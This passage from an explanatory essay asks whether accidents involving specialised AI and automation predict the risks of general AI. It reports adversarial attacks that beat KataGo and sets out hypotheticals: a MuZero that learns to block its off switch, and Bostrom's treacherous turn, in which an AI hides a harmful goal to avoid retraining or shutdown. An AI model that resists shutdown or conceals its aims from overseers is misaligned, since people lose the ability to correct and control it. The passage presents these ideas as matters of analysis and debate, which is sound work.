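AlphaZero also reached a superhuman level at Go and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits it with being the first program to show that play can be both general and strong. This generality is in the training method. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and almost the same settings for all three games, but trained a separate copy for each. The chess copy cannot place a stone on a Go board because none of its 4,672 outputs represents that move.

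A trained program can also be surprisingly weak within its own game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. The attacking program, or adversary, played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but not look inside the network. It started against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

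The first adversary exploited the rule that two passes in a row end the game. KataGo, playing without search, passed when it was behind on points under the scoring rules it had trained on, and it lost 99.9 per cent of the games. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second adversary against the corrected version of KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. The adversary won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, or steps of search, for each move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. With ten million visits a move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and that estimate often fell sharply only one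 move before the capture.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose.

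Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had already begun the first, which starts a small share of training games from positions where the ring attack is under way. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained an adversary to find a new attack, then trained KataGo against it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, to test whether the network type caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

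| Defence | Adversary's wins against 512 visits a move | Adversary's wins against 65,536 visits a move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 91% (December 2023 version) | 56% (May 2024 version) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Not comparable | 78% |

The percentages come from several different adversaries, so a row does not show how extra search affects a single attack. The 91 per cent came from a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The others all came from variations on the ring.

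The defences did make attacks harder. Each version of KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against, and the adversary that scored 81 per cent won only 4 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. But new adversaries kept beating KataGo, often with a small fraction of the computing that had gone into the defence. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. It gets no reward for learning about those positions, just as it gets none for learning about power switches.

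These results help both sides of the argument about AI doom. They suggest that a machine can far outclass people on average and still have weaknesses that people can exploit, which would be useful against a hostile one. But Wang and colleagues needed a copy of KataGo that did not change while they attacked it, and people might not have that advantage against a hostile machine. The results also give reason to doubt that testing would catch such weaknesses. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these flaws before. Its developers could not remove the weakness even once they knew exactly what was wrong, in a game with simple rules and a clear winner. A similar gap in what a machine had learned about human welfare would be much harder to find and would do much more harm.

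### Do small changes to the rules defeat a game program?

In his Popular Science extract, Pinker called each AI system of the 2010s an "idiot savant" and said that a game-playing program couldn't handle the slightest change in the scoring rules. KataGo failed even without a rule change, by passing too early. But DeepMind soon built a program that could learn the rules for itself.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced this program, MuZero. AlphaZero uses the rules of chess to work out what the board will look like after each imagined move. MuZero instead turns what it observes into a string of numbers and learns to predict how those numbers will change after each action, what reward will follow, and who is likely to win. It receives a list of the moves that are legal now, but looks ahead using only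 its own predictions. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. It also beat the previous best system in 42 of 57 Atari video games.

MuZero shows that one method can learn dozens of different sets of rules. But Pinker was talking about a trained program whose rules later change, and he may still be right about that. Suppose a chess tournament decides that stalemate, normally a draw, now counts as a win for the side that causes it. Once someone updates AlphaZero's rules, its search will correctly score any stalemate it reaches, but its network will still score more distant ones as draws. MuZero would probably do worse at first, because it uses its network's prediction even for positions where the game is over. The weakness Pinker described is real, but retraining either program under the new rule would fix it within hours.

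MuZero also loosens one of the four features that confine a chess engine. It learns its own model of the world instead of being given a board, and the model's internal numbers can represent anything that helps to predict rewards. In Atari it chooses among 18 joystick actions, none of which affects whether the console stays on. Suppose the experimenters often switched the console off in the middle of a game, which lost MuZero points, and added a nineteenth action that blocked the off switch. Training would then favour blocking the switch, as it favours any other action that raises the score. MuZero would still only play video games, but the experimenters would have made the off switch part of the game.

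## What goes wrong when autopilots and other specialised systems are in daily use?

A chess engine is harmless partly because nothing outside the game depends on its moves. Autopilots, trading programs and driverless cars control planes, money and traffic, so their failures can kill or ruin people. Investigators have traced the worst of those failures to false sensor readings, badly installed software, and people who trusted or misunderstood the machine.

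### How an autopilot holds an altitude

An autopilot is a control loop. It repeatedly measures something, such as altitude, compares the measurement with the value the pilot has set, and moves the controls to reduce the difference.

Suppose the pilot sets 10,000 metres while the plane is at 9,900. A simple autopilot might ask for a climb of 1 metre per second for every 10 metres of error, up to a limit of 8 metres per second. If it made a correction every five seconds, the plane would climb like this:

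| Time (seconds) | Altitude (metres) | Error (metres) | Climb (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 | 8 (the limit) |
| 5 | 9,940 | 60 | 6 |
| 10 | 9,970 | 30 | 3 |
| 15 | 9,985 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 9,992.5 | 7.5 | 0.75 |

The climb slows as the error shrinks, so the plane levels off smoothly. Without the limit, the first correction would have been 10 metres per second. Real autopilots make corrections many times a second and also allow for the plane's speed and momentum.

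The autopilot responds to the altimeter's reading, which may differ from the real altitude. If the altimeter reads 100 metres too low, the autopilot will hold the plane 100 metres too high and detect no error. Airliners therefore carry two or three sensors for important quantities. The computer can compare them and then either ignore one that disagrees with the others or hand control back to the crew. Either pilot can also disconnect the autopilot by pressing a button on the control column or sidestick.

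A conventional autopilot is plain automation. Engineers write its rules by hand, and it learns nothing from experience.

### Certification and the argument from testing

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to show regulators how each system could fail and how bad the result would be. More serious failures must be rarer. A "major" failure, which noticeably adds to the crew's workload, is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" one is allowed once in 10 million hours, and a "catastrophic" one, which would probably destroy the plane, once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. For the most critical software, developers must also trace the code back to written requirements and show that their tests exercise it thoroughly.

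Duplicate sensors make the billion-hour target achievable. If two sensors each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰). The calculation is badly wrong if the same event can disable both.

Pinker relies on this kind of engineering when he argues that AI is like any other technology. In his Popular Science extract he writes that it is "tested before it is implemented, and constantly tweaked for efficacy and safety". He adds that no program had yet moved towards taking over the lab or enslaving its programmers. Driverless cars fit his description quite well. Google began its project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund.

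But testing is much stricter in some industries than in others. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, can check the certifications afterwards. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind Tesla's certification, including its decisions that some safety standards did not apply to the car (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

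Aviation's methods are also hard to apply to machine-learning systems. An inspector can trace a line of hand-written code to the requirement it fulfils, but a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set by training, none of which corresponds to a requirement on its own.

### How automation brought down airliners and a trading firm

The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification even though one faulty sensor could lead to a crash. Its engines were larger and further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had graded an unwanted push as a "major" failure because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise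 and correct it.

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. The flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down, the captain brought it up, and MCAS pushed it down again because the reading was still high. According to Indonesia's transport safety committee, this happened more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The crew on the plane's previous flight had faced the same fault and landed safely after switching off the motor that moves the tail.

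After the crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator reminded pilots about that switch but kept the planes flying. Less than five months later, another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. That crew did switch off the motor, but they couldn't move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying.

Regulators then grounded the 737 MAX, and it did not return to service in the United States for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never too hard for the pilots to counteract by pulling back.

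MCAS probably came closer than any other recorded system to fighting its operators, but it did not represent the pilots or their wish to climb. It would have stopped pushing the nose down as soon as the sensor reading fell. The case supports Pinker's claim that engineers fix the faults they find, although the fix came only after 346 deaths, 157 of them in a second crash, after the first had revealed the danger.

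The autopilot on Air France flight 447 worked as its designers intended. In June 2009 the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the plane. The probes were duplicates, but their failures were not independent because the same ice blocked them.

France's accident investigation bureau found that the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. The ice cleared within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The stall warning added to the confusion because it went silent when the measured speed fell so low that the computer treated it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane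 hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Airlines replaced the probes with a type less prone to icing, and pilots received more training in stalls and in flying by hand at high altitude.

This accident complicates the idea that people can always switch off a troublesome machine. When they do, somebody has to take over its job, often in conditions the machine could not handle.

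A trading program can do damage faster than people can work out what is wrong. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, started using new software to send customers' orders to the market. A technician had copied the new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The code reused an on-off setting that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. Power Peg used to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's request, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count and had not retested the function.

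The eighth server therefore kept buying and selling. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million. Staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those too. Knight had no automatic limit to halt trading when its losses or holdings grew too large. A rival acquired the company the next year, and the regulator fined it $12 million and required an independent review of its controls.

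All of these systems were plain automation, with rules simple enough that investigators could later work out exactly why each one acted as it did. This is much harder with a system that has learned its behaviour.

### Are driverless cars safer than people?

Driverless cars combine learned and hand-written parts, and both can fail. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at her phone. US accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

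In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger cite this crash as an example of how accidents combine errors at several levels, from weak regulation to inattentive operators. They think prevention should concentrate on the main cause, which they take to be the software's failure to recognise pedestrians. The investigators instead named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. This disagreement affects what prevention should target, because better software would not make a bored supervisor pay attention.

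Waymo's taxis have no supervisor in the car. The company's safety page compares them with human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas up to June 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
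| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, whoever was at fault. For the human benchmark, it divides the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drive in the same areas, excluding freeways. It then adjusts the benchmark to reflect where in each city its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) presented the method in a peer-reviewed journal after 56.7 million miles, although Waymo's own researchers led the work.

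Police never hear about an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to make up for them. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 per cent to about 74 per cent. Waymo would therefore keep most of its advantage even if the national estimate is wrong for these cities.

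The insurers' institute reached a similar result after sorting crashes more strictly. Its researchers examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases where the automation was not engaged. They judged that only 22 per cent of the remaining 736 crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was only 35 per cent below the human rate, and in Austin, where there was little data, it was 4 per cent above.

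Sorting incidents this way also makes some crash totals less alarming. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but those records can include any physical contact with a person, vehicle or object.

Critics quoted by Infobae object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the figures mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo set out to answer whether streets with more Waymos would be safer than they are now, and the objection matters less for that question than for whether the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re have also compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of people driving the latest models, and found about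 90 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo over 25 million miles. This is good evidence against the objection, though Waymo helped to produce it.

Nobody can yet make the same comparison for deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo has not driven far enough to report fatal crashes separately in its statistics. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers might cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. One or two deaths either way would greatly change the comparison.

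Phil Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that company dashboards can serve as public relations and play down rare situations, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo's recalls partly support his argument. In 2025 regulators learned that its cars sometimes slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove past them. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, one while a student was crossing, and schools in Atlanta recorded another six. That December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator.

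The update evidently did not solve the problem at once. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA began examining the remedy in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

In the first half of 2026, Waymo also recalled software that could drive cars into standing water (NHTSA, 2026) and software that could enter closed construction zones on freeways. The construction-zone recall covered 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). After the freeway incidents, the company restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes. It started updating the cars on 16 June and began returning to freeways nine days later (NHTSA, 2026). None of this appears in Waymo's comparison with human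 drivers, which covers only surface streets.

These faults don't cancel out the lower injury rate. Human drivers rarely mistake a flooded road for a passable one, but they are much more likely than software to be drunk, tired or distracted. The software has different weaknesses, which are shared by every car running the same version. Not every accident is evidence of a weakness. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, but the child had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle and a human driver might have hit them too. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation.

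### What happens when a person has to supervise?

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports the agency's review of 956 crashes. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated to the inquiry. The other 467 fell into three groups:

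- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering function by accident.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.

Thirteen of the crashes killed a total of 14 people, and foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Autopilot did so much of the driving that people trusted it, and its checks on their attention were too weak to keep them watching.

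Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings and controls. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that nearly 99 per cent of the cars had the update by January 2026, but that doesn't show that the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) opened a further inquiry after 20 crashes in updated cars, and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

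Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras and is supposed to detect when glare, dust or fog impairs them and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which FSD apparently failed to do so. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect the problem or gave no alert until just before the impact. Tesla calculated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In July 2026 the regulator was still asking Tesla for data, as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows. A separate investigation covers more than 50 reports of traffic violations by cars using FSD, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

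A supervisor can correct an error only if they notice it in time. With FSD, the driver may see the glare but not know that the car has lost sight of the vehicle ahead. IIHS adds that attention fades because watching a machine is monotonous, and that many drivers trust partial automation too much. A system that makes fewer errors could worsen this problem, because its driver would have less reason to keep watching.

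Some faults are as minor and fixable as Pinker's argument suggests. NHTSA received reports of about 100 crashes involving a feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla with a phone. All the crashes it linked to the feature happened at low speed, and nobody was hurt. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case in April 2026.

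### Medical AI and the problem of the wrong target

By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. Makers usually get authorisation by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often requires no new clinical trial.

Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues examined 950 medical devices that use AI in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. They found that 60 of them, about 6 per cent, had been recalled a total of 182 times, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation. The figures suggest that some testing now happens on patients, but they do not show how many patients were harmed, because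 a recall may only mean a software correction.

Hospitals also use prediction software that has never been through this process. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on their own hospital's records. In 2021 they reported that it had missed 67 per cent of patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Its developer, Epic, later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. A model that works in one hospital may fail in another that treats different patients or keeps records differently.

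An algorithm for choosing patients who needed extra care predicted each patient's future medical costs, and hospitals used the result as a measure of how ill the patient would be. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on them. Correcting the gap would have raised the Black share of patients who qualified for extra help from 18 to 47 per cent. The algorithm predicted costs well, but its makers had chosen the wrong objective. This case is the closest here to what people who fear designed AI describe, though the software only produced a score.

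### Sorting the failures

Incident databases let researchers compare failures across industries. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, has collected more than a thousand cases since 2020, mostly from news reports. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include the 737 MAX, one of its first entries. The cases in the table come from official investigations, published research and press reports. They are sorted by main cause, though several have more than one cause.

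| System | Failure | Main cause | Type | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down | Bad input from one sensor | Plain automation | 346 deaths |
| Air France 447 | Autopilot disconnected and the crew stalled the plane | Bad input, then confusion | Plain automation | 228 deaths |
| Knight Capital | Program sent unwanted orders | Faulty installation and an old bug | Plain automation | Over $460 million |
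| Uber test car | Car did not predict a pedestrian's path | Unfamiliar conditions and an inattentive driver | Partly learned | 1 death |
| Tesla Autopilot | Drivers did not take over in time | Overtrust and misuse | Partly learned | 14 deaths in 13 crashes |
| Tesla FSD | Car did not notice or warn about blinded cameras | Bad input | Learned | 9 crashes, 1 death |
| Waymo | Cars passed stopped school buses | Software fault, still under inquiry | Partly learned | At least 25 violations |
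| Sepsis model | Missed two-thirds of cases at one hospital | Unfamiliar conditions | Learned | Not measured |
| Extra-care algorithm | Ranked patients by cost | Wrong objective | Learned | Less help for sick Black patients |
| Deepfake video call | Fraudsters impersonated a firm's executives | Deliberate misuse | Learned | About $25 million |

In the deepfake case, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent money to criminals in 2024 after a video call with computer-generated colleagues. The software worked as intended, and the criminals using it caused the harm. Turchin and Denkenberger expect deliberate misuse to be one of the greatest dangers of specialised AI. They warn that such a system can be superhuman at one harmful task, such as finding weaknesses in computers, without any general intelligence.

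The table cannot show which cause is most common, because it lists prominent cases, not a random sample. Yearly totals in the databases are also hard to interpret. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before, but the rise could reflect more failures, more systems in use or more journalists looking for such stories.

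### Has any specialised system widened its own aims?

In each of the cases above, a specialised system carried on with its usual task, using false information, faulty code or an objective its makers had chosen badly. None took on a new aim, such as keeping itself switched on or gaining control of other equipment. Knight's program did not conceal its trades, and no Tesla has blocked an update. This supports the critics' view of specialised systems, though incidents with general-purpose AI agents in 2026 look rather different.

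The record is weaker evidence than it seems because much is missing from it. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA but not how many miles their cars drive. IIHS says that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for its competitors. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of FSD crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records so heavily redacted that it is unclear how much the public can learn from them.

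Companies may also leave the worst details out of their crash reports. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

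Unreported cases can greatly change an estimate of risk. If an event has never happened in *n* independent trials, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its chance in each trial is below 3/*n*. Suppose 3,000 specialised systems have each run for a year and nobody has reported one that widened its aims. If people would notice and report every such case, the yearly chance for each system is probably below 1 in 1,000. If they would report only one case in ten, that limit rises to 1 in 100.

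The true reporting rate for this kind of failure could be even lower. Crash reports cover injuries, airbags and damage, so an owner would have nothing to report if a system pursued some extra aim without hurting anyone. When harm occurs, investigators can read the rules of a program like MCAS and rule out a hidden aim. They cannot yet do that reliably with a large neural network, so the evidence that learned systems have produced no such cases comes mainly from watching how they behave.

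## Does the record of specialised systems tell us about more general ones?

People have used specialised AI in planes, stock markets and hospitals for decades, and nobody has reported one of these systems trying to take control. Many critics of AI doom infer that designed AI is safe in this respect. Pinker did so in 2018, when he observed that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab. The inference depends on how much a clean record can prove, and on whether future AI will be enough like these systems.

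### How much can a clean record prove?

The limit of 3/*n*, for an event that has never happened in *n* trials, comes from a short calculation. Suppose the event has a chance *p* of happening in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* would make a clean record very unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against a high *p*. Statisticians set the 95 per cent limit at the value of *p* that would give a clean record only a 5 per cent chance:

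- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3 (ln is the natural logarithm)
- For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, used this method to ask how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves. In 2013 American roads saw 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to cover without a single death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Other tests take even longer:

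| What the cars have to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, after no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one* | 11 billion | 161 million |

*With an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

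Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come close to the first figure, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo has also changed its software many times, so those miles were not all driven by the same version. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove safety by test-driving before selling the cars. They recommend adding simulations, tests of particular situations and small pilot schemes, but expect some uncertainty to remain.

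The same arithmetic applies to AI takeovers. Suppose people have run specialised systems for a total of 10 million system-years (one system running for one year counts as one) without a takeover. The chance of a takeover is then probably below 3 in 10 million per system-year. But if the chance were right at that limit, another 10 million system-years would produce three takeovers on average, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. A record without takeovers can show that they are rare per system, but a single one could be enough to end human control.

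That calculation uses the worst rate the record allows, and the likely rate could be much lower. Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule for estimating such chances starts by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, it gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that the next *m* will also be clean, which is about one half when *m* equals *n*.

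Critics can fairly object that nobody should start from Laplace's assumption. Even before Stockfish's first game, it would have been absurd to think that the engine was as likely to take over the world in half its games as in one in a billion. But people know this because they know how the engine works, and millions of harmless games add very little. Critics who cite the record are therefore relying heavily on what they know about the machines that produced it, and they would need a new argument for a machine that works differently.

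### Which systems belong in the record?

The 3/*n* limit assumes that the trials are independent and that the event has the same chance in each. Trials of AI systems are often not independent, because copies of one program share its faults. If the same situation would trigger a shared fault in every copy, a million copies are closer to one trial than to a million.

The second assumption causes more trouble when people use specialised systems to predict general ones. The figures in this table are invented:

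| Type of system | System-years without a takeover | 95% limit per system-year |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems | 10 million | 3 in 10 million |
| General-purpose agents | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Superhuman AI | 0 | No limit |

Pooling all the systems gives a limit of about 3 in 10 million, but this could mislead if applied to agents, which supplied only about one in a thousand of the system-years. The agents' own record allows for a risk up to a thousand times higher. Nobody has run a superhuman AI, so the rule gives no limit for it.

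Safety engineers have noticed the same mistake in claims about cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a system safety mailing list, lists misleading baselines, such as comparing driving in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. The human benchmark also changes over time. American roads had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013.

People who fear AI can reach the opposite forecast by comparing it with a different group of past cases. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) compares machines with competing species. Species have repeatedly outcompeted their rivals in the history of life, so the essay predicts that either people or machines will end up as the most intelligent beings on the planet. Superhuman AI resembles both an autopilot and a rival species in some ways, and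 past cases alone cannot show which resemblance matters. Yudkowsky calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side keeps returning to the comparison that suits it.

Whether the record of specialised systems applies to more general ones depends on which features kept the specialised systems harmless and whether the general ones share them. A chess engine's actions, model of the world, objective and training are all confined to one game. The record of chess engines is good evidence about other systems with those four limits, such as a Go program, weaker evidence about a system that lacks one of them, and almost no evidence about a system that lacks all four.

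### Would a dangerous AI have a clean record anyway?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines how a good record could mislead people. Driverless vehicles and military drones cause some accidents at first. Engineers make the systems smarter, the accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Eventually someone builds an AI smart enough to understand its situation. If it has a goal that people would object to, it does better by cooperating while it is weak, because bad behaviour would lead its makers to retrain it or switch it off. It acts on its goal only when nobody can stop it, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. A well-meaning AI would also behave well while weak, so good behaviour at that stage would not show people which kind they had.

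Weak systems may also behave well because they cannot work out how to do anything else. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Bostrom's remark that dangerous "creative" plans "come into view" only when the software's abilities are high enough. This explanation fits chess engines and autopilots much better than the treacherous turn does, since MCAS, for example, could not make a plan, let alone hide one.

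Bayes' rule shows how much the record of specialised systems should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thinks a designed superhuman AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that specialised systems would certainly have a clean record if it were safe. After seeing a clean record, the person's confidence in safety should be 1/(1 + *q*), where *q* is the chance of a clean record if superhuman AI were dangerous.

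| Chance of a clean record if superhuman AI is dangerous (*q*) | Confidence in safety, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 95% | 51% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 20% | 83% |

For specialised systems, *q* should be high, because even Omohundro's argument about the chess robot gives no reason to expect an engine like Stockfish to resist being switched off. On these figures, the record of chess engines and autopilots should make hardly any difference.

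Critics reply that if bad behaviour confirms the danger and good behaviour is what a cunning machine would show, no record can count against the theory, and that this is a flaw in it. Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a related complaint in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). He thought that the fear of a takeover rested on five assumptions without evidence, which made it "more akin to a religious belief", though he allowed that the assumptions might become true.

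The complaint is not decisive, because Bostrom's theory has consequences for less capable machines as well as for the final moment, when it would be too late to learn anything. Hiding a goal is difficult, since the machine has to know that people are watching, work out what they want to see, and never slip. Unless ability jumps very suddenly, engineers should meet some machines that are clever enough to form a harmful plan but too clumsy to conceal it. The theory would lose much of its support if people gave general agents long tasks, real freedom and plenty of reasons to evade control, and found no sign of evasion over many years. Attempts by such agents to get round their restrictions would add to its support. The recent behaviour of general-purpose agents is therefore much more relevant than the record of autopilots.

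Critics who believe that designed AI will remain an obedient tool should also be able to name some behaviour, short of a catastrophe, that would change their minds.

### The case that intelligence comes in pieces

Critics can still argue from the record of specialised systems if advanced AI stays specialised. In Popular Science, Pinker gives one reason to expect this when he calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", meaning a set of software modules that each contain knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People have gadgets for finding food, making friends and bringing up children. A computer may have one for recognising faces and another for simulating the climate, and neither helps with the other's task. He adds that a system has to learn about the world one domain at a time, by forming explanations and testing them, so it could not become all-knowing by running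 faster or by absorbing the whole internet.

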